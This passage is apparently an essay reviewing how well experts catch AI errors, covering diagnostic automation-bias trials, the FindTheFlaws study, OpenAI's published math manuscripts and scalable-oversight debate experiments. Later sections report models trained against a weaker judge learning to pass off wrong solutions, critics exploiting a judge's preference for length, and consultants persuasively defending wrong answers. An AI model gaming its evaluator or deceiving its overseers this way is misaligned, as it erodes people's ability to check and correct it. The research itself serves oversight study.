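A better-known comparison comes from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that David Rein and colleagues released in 2023 and designed to be hard to answer by searching online. Experts wrote the questions and tried one another's, which showed, for example, whether a chemistry question was hard for physicists. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with PhDs answer 65% correctly, while skilled people from outside the field answer only 34% correctly, even with web access.

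Models have since overtaken the experts. On GPQA Diamond, a selection of 198 of the hardest questions, Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. The human figures probably describe the full set of questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) shows the top eleven models all scoring above 93% as of September 1. A speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* says GPQA stopped separating the best models in the winter of 2025, about two years after its release.

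Taken at face value and corrected for guessing among four options, the human figures imply that experts know about 53% of the answers and skilled outsiders about 12%, close to the values in the worked example. The deference formula would give experts a lead over the outsiders of about 16 points with a model that is right 60% of the time and about 1.5 points with GPT-6 Astra.

Experts may still have an advantage in science, however. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* says that the old benchmarks used short text questions that were easy to grade and on which experts beat models. It calls this approach obsolete and suggests dropping one of these features, for example by including images or longer tasks. On such tasks, experts may still know things that the model doesn't, and so may the professional reviewers discussed in the next section.

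Even on GPQA Diamond, we can't tell from the scores whether an expert could catch the remaining errors. A score of 96.3% leaves about seven wrong answers. If they were spread evenly over what experts know and don't know, an expert would recognize three or four of them and a skilled outsider about one. If the model has learned everything the experts know, neither would recognize any.

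## What professionals catch in medicine, software and mathematics

Exam questions like those in GPQA have short, known answers. Professionals usually judge longer work, such as a diagnosis, a program or a proof, and often nobody has a correct version to compare it with. They also have to find errors during a working day, with the model's answer already in front of them.

Some researchers plant errors in a model's output, which mainly tests whether professionals check what they read. Others collect a model's own mistakes, which tests whether professionals recognize the errors models still make. Few of these studies include laypeople, so most show how often experts miss errors but not whether laypeople would miss more.

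### Physicians who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary references. Half received sound recommendations for every case, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six.

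The physicians who received sound advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physicians' top diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect, because half of the second group's cases contained no planted error. If the errors did no harm in the error-free cases, the adjusted drop in the cases with errors was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* adds that only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the drop may have been even larger among those who read the wrong advice.

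Every physician in the trial had access to ChatGPT, so some of the drop may reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes another study that did measure accuracy without AI. In that simulation with 223 healthcare professionals, wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below this baseline, so some participants would have been right without the advice.

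Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used errors a model made on its own. They asked 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then read an answer, with cited sources, from CORA, an assistant running on the open model Llama 4 Scout, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

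The published counts make it possible to separate the 92 decisions in which CORA was wrong from the 644 in which it was right.

| | Physicians right before advice | Physicians right after advice |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right (644 decisions) | 73% | 90% |
| CORA wrong (92 decisions) | 52% | 34% |

CORA helped overall because it was right seven times out of eight. But when it was wrong, the physicians abandoned about a third of the correct answers they had already found.

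The cited sources seemed to matter a lot. When physicians had the right answer and CORA had the wrong one, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians rated the sources themselves, so those already leaning toward the wrong answer may have rated its sources more generously. If the sources did change physicians' minds, a model that became better at finding plausible support for its mistakes would also become harder to correct.

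### What physicians add to newer models

OpenAI compared physicians with two generations of its models in HealthBench, a test of medical conversations released in May 2025. It worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries to write 5,000 conversations and the criteria for grading the replies. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, physicians could improve replies from the September 2024 models by editing them. By April 2025, unedited replies from the newer models GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored physicians.

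This suggests that physicians had less to add to the newer models, but it doesn't show that they had nothing to add. A model's reply can score higher than a physician's and still contain a mistake the physician would notice. The format also favored the models, because physicians don't usually write chat-style replies to patients. HealthBench gives credit for communication and completeness as well as accuracy, so a physician who corrected one dangerous dose in an otherwise thorough reply might raise its score only slightly.

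Randomized trials also provide little evidence that physicians improve on a capable model. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark for medical second opinions, summarizes three, none of which established that a physician with a model outperforms the model alone. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. In their 2025 trial on patient care, it raised physicians' scores, but they took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians did better with a model than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first or second opinion.

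A physician who corrected some of a model's errors and accepted everything else would outperform the model. The physicians in these trials must therefore have missed most of the errors or overruled the model too often when it was right. In the 2024 trial, they probably made little use of the model's good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for physicians without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. A physician who distrusts a good model may still be excellent at spotting its mistakes, so these scores are weak evidence about how many errors physicians catch.

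### Errors that experts would have made themselves

The invented example in the first section showed how a model can stop making the errors that experts catch easily but keep making the ones that are harder to catch. Data from medicine show signs of this pattern.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) includes a randomized trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without a model's help. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted observations, or 2.3%. The pathologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model in 93 of those 120, but they had already been wrong in 81 of the 93 without assistance. In the other 12, they changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one after seeing the prediction, so deference to the model seems to explain few of their errors.

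The false positive rate of 78% therefore misrepresents how the pathologists used the model. Warning them to be more skeptical might have saved the 12 diagnoses, but it would have done little for the other 81 because the pathologists had no better answer to give.

The dermatologists in the study by Chanda and colleagues show the same pattern. Before they saw any advice, they were right on 73% of the questions that CORA answered correctly and 52% of those it got wrong. If their errors had been unrelated to CORA's, both figures would have been about 71%. An expert's overall accuracy therefore overstates her accuracy on the questions where she needs to correct the model. The deference formula in the previous section does not account for this.

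*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) deliberately selected hard errors. It used 319 medical exam questions, 80% of which GPT-4 had answered wrongly, and excluded any whose answer appeared on the first page of a Google search. Each question went to two of ten clinicians, most of them British doctors, who answered it themselves and evaluated GPT-4's reasoning. They could search the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes per question. Their own answers matched the official key only 51% to 59% of the time, depending on the clinician.

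The researchers set aside 97 questions for which neither clinician gave the official answer, since some of these disagreements may reflect differences between British and American practice rather than mistakes. On the remaining 222, a single clinician accepted 56% of GPT-4's wrong answers and rejected only 8% of the right ones. Nearly all of the five models Recchia and colleagues tested on the same task did better.

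### Programmers and other experts in *FindTheFlaws*

Recchia and colleagues selected computer programs in a similar way but got a very different result. They collected 648 competition problems, each with a proposed program. About half of the programs were correct. The rest contained a subtle bug that GPT-4 had inserted at the researchers' request and then missed when asked to check the program. Programmers accepted 2% of the faulty programs and rejected 1% of the correct ones.

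So an error that a model can't find isn't necessarily hard for an expert to find. The programmers had to prove that a program was faulty by giving an input on which it failed. A clinician who doubts a diagnosis on a written exam has no comparable test. The bugs were also deliberate changes to working programs, and mistakes that a model makes while solving a problem may look different.

*FindTheFlaws* also covers law, surgery and Lojban, where experts reviewed arguments by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sentence by sentence. The table gives both error rates for the human judges.

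| What the experts judged | Wrong items accepted | Right items rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to selected medical questions (one clinician) | 56% | 8% |
| Sentences about law (one expert) | 18% | 4% |
| Sentences about Lojban (one expert) | 13% | 1% |
| Sentences about surgery (vote of three clinicians) | 10% | 9% |
| Programs | 2% | 1% |

The expert clearly outperformed every model only in Lojban. Few people write in this language, so models have probably had little text to learn from, while the reviewers who set the standard had spent years in its community. Knowledge should give an expert a lasting lead in such a case, but the tested models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may be more proficient in Lojban. *FindTheFlaws* also lists "expert baselines" for science and mathematics, but these came from a model that had access to the correct solution, so they don't measure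 what human experts catch.

The rates for law, surgery and Lojban are probably too favorable to the experts. Other experts decided which sentences were wrong, and the researchers left out sentences on which these reviewers disagreed, including about a fifth of those on surgery. A mistake that every reviewer overlooked would count as a correct sentence, so the rates measure only how often one expert misses errors that other experts notice. The programs don't have this problem, because test cases had confirmed each bug.

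Programmers did much worse when no test could expose the fault. In one task, they read explanations of whether a program worked. When an explanation reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning, the programmers' description of the flaw matched the reference description only 26% of the time. Recchia and colleagues found that both people and models often missed subtle errors in these explanations, though the low agreement may also mean the task was ambiguous.

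Much of the work in a real software project resembles this harder task. Code can pass every test and still be difficult to maintain or unsuited to the rest of the program. A reviewer who knows the project may notice this, but the near-perfect scores on competition problems don't measure how often reviewers do.

### Mathematicians and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians have less experience than physicians in checking models, and the amount of material to check has grown abruptly. In October 2025, OpenAI employees announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, objected right away. "Open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. GPT-5 had found existing papers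 he had missed.

The episode shows little about whether mathematicians can find errors in a model's reasoning. Bloom needed no technical check because he knew what his own list meant, and the false claim came from people at OpenAI, not from a faulty proof.

A year later, on October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and released the results it considered significant, grouped into 372 families. An independent panel of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but did not endorse the findings.

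The first serious flaw, a sign error, surfaced within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because the error invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two relied. The company also revised 14 others, repairing proofs or correcting claims in some.

Sources disagree about who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI credited an internal audit, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. If the audit found it, the quick withdrawal is not evidence that mathematicians reading the papers catch such errors quickly.

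The withdrawn and revised manuscripts together make up 2.4% of the total. This is not an estimate of how many contain errors, because people had hardly begun to read the manuscripts. Nobody yet knows how many of the results are wrong, so a false positive rate can't be calculated.

About 42% of the manuscripts' main results come with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and this reduces the uncertainty about them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the work to be correct or repairable but thinks that some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* points out that even when a result has a Lean proof, mathematicians still have to judge its assumptions and importance.

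Specialists' early reactions are better evidence of how much effort checking takes than of how many errors there are. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had been formally verified. He expects the community to need time to accept the results. The model used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking for an average result, while reviewing a major mathematical claim typically takes months or years.

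Experts could not understand some manuscripts at all. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recounts that a senior colleague couldn't make sense of the paper on one of his favorite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said much the same about some of the texts he saw.

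An expert who rejects every proof he can't follow will accept few false ones, but he'll also reject true ones. Mathematicians can work this way because leaving a result unaccepted does little harm, but a physician can't reject every unclear recommendation while a patient waits. Skepticism may therefore protect mathematics from wrong proofs for longer than it protects medicine from wrong advice, though the number of unaccepted results that might be true would grow.

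### Why checking slackens

Experts also miss errors that they could easily catch if they looked. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) recruited ten scientists and engineers with 10 to 45 years of research experience to judge AI answers about their own papers. Each expert chose three papers and asked a system based on a small open model twelve questions about them. The experts first commented freely on the answers, then reviewed them again with a checklist of 34 questions.

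Without the checklist, all ten noticed where the system had misinterpreted a paper. One objected to its definition of a diffractive optic, which sounded sophisticated but listed reflection and refraction among the ways such an optic works. But only one systematically checked whether the citations were correct. Another found a fabricated detail by chance because the system had gotten their own name wrong. With the checklist, at least five found invented citation details (the paper's table lists eight).

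Checking a citation takes no special skill, and these scientists knew the material as well as anyone could. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suspect that the scientists didn't know models often invent citations and had too little time to look each one up. The checklist helped but was tiring to use. The model was small and old and probably made more mistakes than a current model would, so the scientists' failure to catch them can't be explained by the errors being rare.

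There is still good reason to expect people to check less as errors become rarer. The time that an evaluator has to invest for each error she finds is

minutes per error caught = minutes per answer / (share of answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers she catches)

The clinician in *FindTheFlaws* who accepted 56% of the wrong answers caught the other 44%. At 29 minutes per question, with 72% of the answers wrong, this clinician would catch an error about every hour and a half. If only 2.3% of the answers were wrong, as with the lung model, the clinician would catch one about every 48 hours of checking. Someone who goes more than a working week without finding an error will be tempted to check less.

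For the first 149 questions, the clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* didn't know that the researchers had chosen questions that were hard for GPT-4. Before the remaining 170, they learned that it got only 20% of such questions right. The one clinician who worked on every question then agreed with GPT-4 less often (58% of the time, down from 69%) and matched the official key more often (58%, up from 46%). The other clinicians' results hardly changed. Because the improvement was in one person and there was no random assignment, it may have had other causes, such as practice.

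Older research on automation concerns workload more than rare errors. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes Parasuraman and Manzey's review of aviation, medical and military studies, which found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when their mental workload is high. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) similarly observed that people evaluating language models relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written wrong answers as the tasks became denser. To isolate the effect of rarity, researchers would have to give two groups of evaluators the same errors, mixed with many correct answers for one group and few for the other.

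Checking fewer answers would shrink the expert advantage even if experts lost no skill. In the earlier example, the expert accepts 20% of the wrong answers and the layperson accepts 50%. Suppose these rates apply only to the answers they check, and that they accept all the others.

| Share of answers that both check | Expert catches | Layperson catches | Difference | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
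| 100% | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 4.0 |
| 50% | 40% | 25% | 15 points | 2.0 |
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 3 points | 1.7 |

In the Elo model, the ratio of odds stays the same when the opponent becomes more capable. Here it falls because the expert's knowledge doesn't help with answers she never examines. If the ratio falls in an experiment, experts may no longer be able to recognize the errors, or they may have stopped looking for them. More attention would fix only the second problem.

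*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial of warnings meant to direct physicians' attention. All 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and researchers had planted errors in its advice on three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on three other models' ratings of how reliable its recommendation was. This group scored 7.6 points higher. The warnings may have made the physicians look more closely, but part of the gain may have come from the other models' ratings rather than the physicians' own checking. Because both groups received wrong advice, the trial doesn't show how much the errors lowered scores. It also doesn't show whether physicians resist wrong advice from ChatGPT-5.1 better than they resisted it from ChatGPT-4o, because researchers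 planted the errors for both models.

### Comparing experts with less experienced people

The 14-point drop among physicians given wrong advice is a warning about patient safety, but it doesn't measure the expert advantage, because no laypeople did the same task. With the same advice, laypeople might have dropped by 5 points or by 40. The results for the dermatologists, the pathologists and the clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* also show experts failing, with no untrained group for comparison.

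Before recruiting the ten scientists for their study of scientific papers, Martin-Boyle and colleagues had two experts and a developer of language models label the problems in 68 answers. Of the 49 types of problem they named, 20 came from both the experts and the developer, 15 only from the experts and 14 only from the developer. In one answer, the developer noted missing information, while the expert also noticed that the system had the order of some tests wrong. The counts suggest that people trained in the field notice different problems than a specialist in language models does. They don't show who caught more errors, because they cover types of problem rather than individual errors.

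A study of radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues comes closest to measuring the advantage. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists with different levels of experience rated 50 mammograms. They saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

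| Experience | Right with correct suggestions | Right with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong suggestions misled even the very experienced radiologists on many images, but their odds of a correct rating were about 3.4 times those of the inexperienced group. That equals a lead of about 210 Elo points, close to the invented lead of 200 in the earlier example. The sample is small, and all participants were radiologists, so a comparison with laypeople might show a larger gap. According to the medical education review cited earlier, junior trainees and non-specialists also agree with wrong AI output more often.

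The most and least experienced radiologists were less than 3 points apart when the suggestions were correct, but almost 26 points apart when they were wrong. A hospital whose software is usually right would see little difference between its senior and junior radiologists in everyday work, and could conclude that experience no longer matters.

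## Stronger judges against stronger persuaders

The radiologists who saw made-up suggestions had nobody arguing with them. A chatbot can defend a wrong answer, and developers can have a second model argue against it. How much a judge's skill helps against a persuasive model depends heavily on whether that second model is present.

### One adviser or two

Suppose a judge has to answer a question about a short story she can't read. In this invented example, a mechanic on a mining ship locks the captain out of the engine room, and the judge has to say why. She can choose the right answer, that the mechanic has secretly shut down an engine, or the wrong one, that the mechanic thinks the captain has an infectious disease.

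In consultancy, a single adviser who has read the story argues for one of the answers. The judge doesn't know whether that answer is right, and decides after three rounds. Suppose the adviser has to defend the wrong answer. It quotes a line in which the mechanic hasn't slept since the captain began to cough. The judge asks whether the mechanic has taken any precautions, and the adviser quotes another line, in which she puts on a mask.

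Both quotations are genuine, but the adviser left out a later line where the mechanic says the cough and the mask are only about dust. The judge would have had to ask the right question to learn of that line, and the adviser's task was to steer her away from it.

In debate, two advisers who have read the story argue for opposite answers. They write their arguments at the same time, then read each other's and respond in the next round. The adviser arguing for the wrong answer again quotes the line about the cough, but now its opponent replies with the line about dust, so the judge doesn't need to know what to ask.

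### Judges who couldn't read the story

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran both set-ups on questions from QuALITY, the reading test that Bowman and colleagues had used. Only the advisers could read the story. A tool marked every quotation that matched the text, and the researchers told judges to trust only those. Consultants could write 300 words per round and debaters 150 each, so judges read about the same amount either way.

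Thirty people trained as judges. The researchers kept 21 of them, selecting for agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations rather than for accuracy. In the final phase, these judges made 953 decisions without learning the correct answers. Language models judged the same kinds of exchanges.

| What the judge had | People | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
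| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| The full story | 89% (earlier estimate) | 93% |

People who read a debate were right almost as often as people in an earlier study who had read the story itself. The real gap is probably larger, because Khan and colleagues used only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly. The debate judges also had a fair sense of when they might be wrong. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those.

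Khan and colleagues call anyone with access to the story an "expert", whether adviser or judge, so the experiment doesn't compare professionals with laypeople. It is useful here because they varied how persuasive the advisers were and how capable the judges were.

### Why an opponent changes the result

To make an adviser more persuasive, the researchers had it write up to 32 versions of an argument and had another model choose the one most likely to win over a judge. That model couldn't see the story either, so it selected for persuasiveness rather than truth. Only model judges took part in these comparisons, and the human judges saw only strong advisers.

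More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, whereas more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. Simple arithmetic shows why consultancy gets worse. Let a be the chance that the judge accepts the answer of a consultant who is right, and b the chance that she accepts the answer of one who is wrong, which is her false positive rate. If consultants are right half the time,

accuracy = 1/2 + (a − b)/2

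Greater persuasiveness pushes both a and b toward 100%. If both reach it, the judge accepts whatever she hears and is right half the time. If a rises from 90% to 95% and b from 40% to 70%, accuracy falls from 75% to 62.5%, even though the consultant has also become more convincing when it is right. Khan and colleagues suspect that RLHF had already made their models good at arguing for right answers, leaving more room to improve at arguing for wrong ones.

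In a debate, only one adviser can win, so judge accuracy depends on the difference between a model's Elo rating when it argues for the right answer and its rating when it argues for the wrong one. If extra skill adds 100 points to both ratings, accuracy doesn't change, which would fit the nearly flat debater ratings that Engels and colleagues found. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the rating for arguing the right answer rose more than the rating for arguing the wrong one. A 200-point lead for the right answer gives 76% accuracy, about what the model judges achieved, and the human judges' 88% corresponds to a lead of about 350 points.

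An opponent therefore cancels out some of the persuasion. Extra skill helped the truth more than the falsehood with these stories and these models, but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that it will in other cases.

More capable judges were more accurate at every level of debater strength. GPT-4-Turbo judged the same debates more accurately than both Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Better prior knowledge of the answers can't explain much of this advantage, because model judges without an adviser scored no better than chance. It might explain much of the advantage in Engels and colleagues' debates.

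In consultancy, however, a more capable judge was hardly any more accurate. When the researchers had GPT-4-Turbo judge each exchange several times and took the majority verdict, accuracy likewise rose by about four points in debate but fell slightly in consultancy. If this carries over to people, an expert's judgment is much more valuable when someone shows her the relevant evidence.

But these judges knew only what the advisers told them, whereas a physician can check a model's advice against her own knowledge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models to win approval from judges that could read each mathematics problem, with no opponent arguing against the models. Within one family of models, the trained models fooled larger judges less. The experiment was too small to separate the effect of the judge's ability from the effect of the gap between judge and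 model, but it suggests that a better judge can have some advantage even without an opponent if she can check the answer herself.

### The truth needs evidence that judges can check

Khan and colleagues also varied what the advisers could show a model judge. The judge was most accurate when advisers could only quote the story, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. Free argument helped the side with the wrong answer. Stronger debaters used more genuine quotations and fewer invented ones, so they were persuasive partly because their evidence was better.

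The human judges' mistakes support the same conclusion. In debates, judges erred mostly because the adviser arguing for the right answer had chosen poor quotations. In consultancy, they erred mostly because they failed to get the key quotation out of an adviser arguing for the wrong answer. Letting judges ask questions during a debate did not change their accuracy.

Julian Michael and colleagues introduced this hidden-story set-up in 2023, mostly with people as debaters. They found that debate beat consultancy when people argued, but found no benefit when GPT-4 did. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many errors in their consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

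In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) went beyond hidden stories to tasks such as mathematics, code and logic, using models in place of human judges. Debate still did better than consultancy. But when judges could see everything the debaters saw, those who watched a debate weren't reliably more accurate than those who answered alone. Stronger debaters again raised judges' accuracy, though by less than in Khan and colleagues' experiment. Much of debate's benefit in the story task may therefore come from passing on hidden information, and a professional who already has the patient's file would gain less from that.

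Human judges of debates also respond to style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In some debates, one side used logical fallacies, needless jargon, extra length or repeated first impressions. These manipulations moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers kept only manipulations that had changed the verdict of at least one model, so those in an average debate are probably less effective. Speaking order had a larger effect. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

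Professional training might help evaluators avoid being persuaded by needless jargon, since a specialist can tell when a technical term adds nothing. Liu and colleagues didn't recruit specialists, whose training would have been of little use for the detective stories anyway.

### Training the debaters

Choosing the best of 32 drafts applies only mild optimization pressure compared with training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker Gemini judge as the reward. When the solver had no opponent, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

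In a second set-up, the researchers also trained the same model as a critic that argued against each solution. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. A still weaker judge was easier to exploit, but adding a round in which the solver could answer the critic made up for this.

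However, the critic could also exploit the judge, so an opponent protects a judge only if the two sides are reasonably balanced. In early runs without a word limit, the critic's objections grew longer until it won almost every time, because the judge favored length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, and they think that without such constraints, training on debate would probably end with debaters exploiting the judge.

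### Wrong advisers on Covid

People come to most real questions with opinions of their own. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on Covid and 34 skeptics to judge whether specific claims were true, such as how well homemade masks filter particles compared with surgical ones. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o with access to scientific sources, and judges could question them over three rounds. (The researchers tried climate claims too, with model judges.)

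Debate raised overall accuracy from 63% to 70%, and consultancy left it at about 60%. The consultancy average combines two large effects in opposite directions, which can be separated using the published counts.

| Adviser | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant who was right (218 sessions) | 62% | 84% |
| Consultant who was wrong (230 sessions) | 61% | 37% |
| Two debaters (448 sessions) | 63% | 70% |

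Only 49% of people who started with the right answer kept it after speaking to a consultant who was wrong, and among those with mainstream views, only 40% did. Agreeing with the scientific consensus in general evidently didn't equip them to defend a specific claim. In debates, where they also heard a case for the wrong answer, people with mainstream views kept about 87% of their right answers.

Compared with consultancy, where the judge hears from a lone adviser, debate cuts the chance of choosing the wrong answer from 63% to 30% when the adviser is wrong, but raises it from 16% to 30% when the adviser is right. If these rates held however reliable the adviser was, consultancy would be more accurate on average once the adviser was right more than about 70% of the time. Current models are right more often than that on many questions.

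So experiments in which consultants are wrong half the time make consultancy look worse than an ordinary chatbot. They are still informative about cases where the model is wrong and someone needs to notice, which are the cases that matter for the expert advantage.

### When neither side can find the flaw

A short story contains everything a debater needs to refute a false claim about it, but a long technical argument can be harder to refute. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, and in 2020 they described a problem they called obfuscated arguments: a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that no one can locate.

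Suppose a debater defends a false conclusion with a 100-step argument that contains one error. Her opponent knows the conclusion is false, perhaps because he has solved the problem another way. The judge doesn't check every step of a long argument. The opponent chooses a step to dispute, and the debate focuses on that step, narrowing until the question is simple enough for the judge to decide. But if all 100 steps look equally plausible to the opponent, he has a 1% chance of choosing the one with the error.

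An honest debater who can't find the error in an opponent's argument can still tell the judge that there must be one. But a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument, so the judge learns little from the claim. Making both debaters more capable doesn't necessarily help, because the one who built the argument may not know where the error is either. An expert judge would have to find the error herself, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

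This would undermine the encouraging result from the story experiment. There, more skill made debaters relatively better at defending the truth, but a quotation could expose any lie. Where errors are hard to locate, debaters might use extra skill to build arguments that nobody can refute.

Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to address the problem. One debater, the prover, breaks its argument into steps. The other, the estimator, states how likely each step is to be true, without having to find the error. The prover then challenges one of these estimates as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that step in the same way.

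In the example, the estimator could give every step a 99% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the argument no longer supports its conclusion. The prover gains nothing on average by challenging the estimates, because 99% is the correct figure for anyone who can't tell the steps apart.

An unfair estimator could use the same trick against a sound argument of 100 steps. The protocol therefore assumes that true claims have stable arguments, whose conclusions survive small errors in the estimates. An argument that reaches its conclusion by several independent routes might qualify, but one that fails if any of its 100 steps is slightly doubtful does not. The method also needs debaters with comparable computing resources and a judge who answers the simple questions at the end correctly. If these assumptions hold, the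 honest side can win without doing vastly more work than the dishonest side.

It is unknown how many important questions have stable arguments. The protocol also still needs good judges. A question that is simple for a cardiologist may be impossible for a layperson, so a debate with an expert judge could stop earlier and have fewer steps where something can go wrong.

### Wrong answers used to be badly argued

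Testing any of this requires models that can argue well for a wrong answer. In 2024, researchers at New York University ran two pilots in which people with no programming experience judged what a piece of code would output. The researchers wanted judges and advisers to differ in understanding, rather than in access to a hidden text. Each pilot had five judges, who could search the web but rarely did.

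GPT-4-Turbo couldn't argue competently for the wrong output on easy questions, and Claude 3 Opus made obvious mistakes on harder ones, even when defending the right output. Judges did well with a single consultant. The researchers took this as a sign that the experiment wasn't working, because a consultant with a large advantage should often have fooled the judges. The researchers dropped the project and didn't count it as evidence against debate.

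Newer models seem to have overcome this weakness, at least outside programming. Carro and colleagues also tested consultancy, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing for true or false statements about unfamiliar technologies. Laypeople were right 51% of the time before talking to the consultant and 49% afterward. By the formula for consultancy, accuracy of about 50% means the model was roughly as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, human judges were right 78% of the time, which implies that consultants convinced them 56 percentage points more often when right than when wrong. The tasks differ too much to credit the whole change to better models, since Khan and colleagues' judges could rely on verified quotations.

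Laypeople scored 58% after reading Carro and colleagues' debates, also far below the 88% in the story experiment, but combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65%. Results for model judges varied widely. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%.

A weak judge may thus be worse off with a debate than without one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) similarly found, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, that debate beat consultancy when the judge was above a capability threshold. This partly revises their earlier paper, which tied the benefit to how much better the critic was than the judge.

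The earlier paper also found that where debate helped, it reduced the false positive rate by 7 to 10 points and hardly affected false alarms. Where debate didn't help, judges had largely stopped checking answers once a critic joined in, and they summarized the critic's objections as if they were testimony.

No debate experiment from 2026 appears to have used professionals as judges in their own field. The results with model judges give some reason to expect professionals to do better than laypeople, as long as they take the time to check the disputed claims.

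## What happens when a model is optimized against its evaluator

The solver that Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained without an opponent became better at getting wrong solutions past its judge, while its accuracy at mathematics fell. It had undergone more optimization pressure, meaning more search or training aimed at output that this judge would approve, without becoming more capable.

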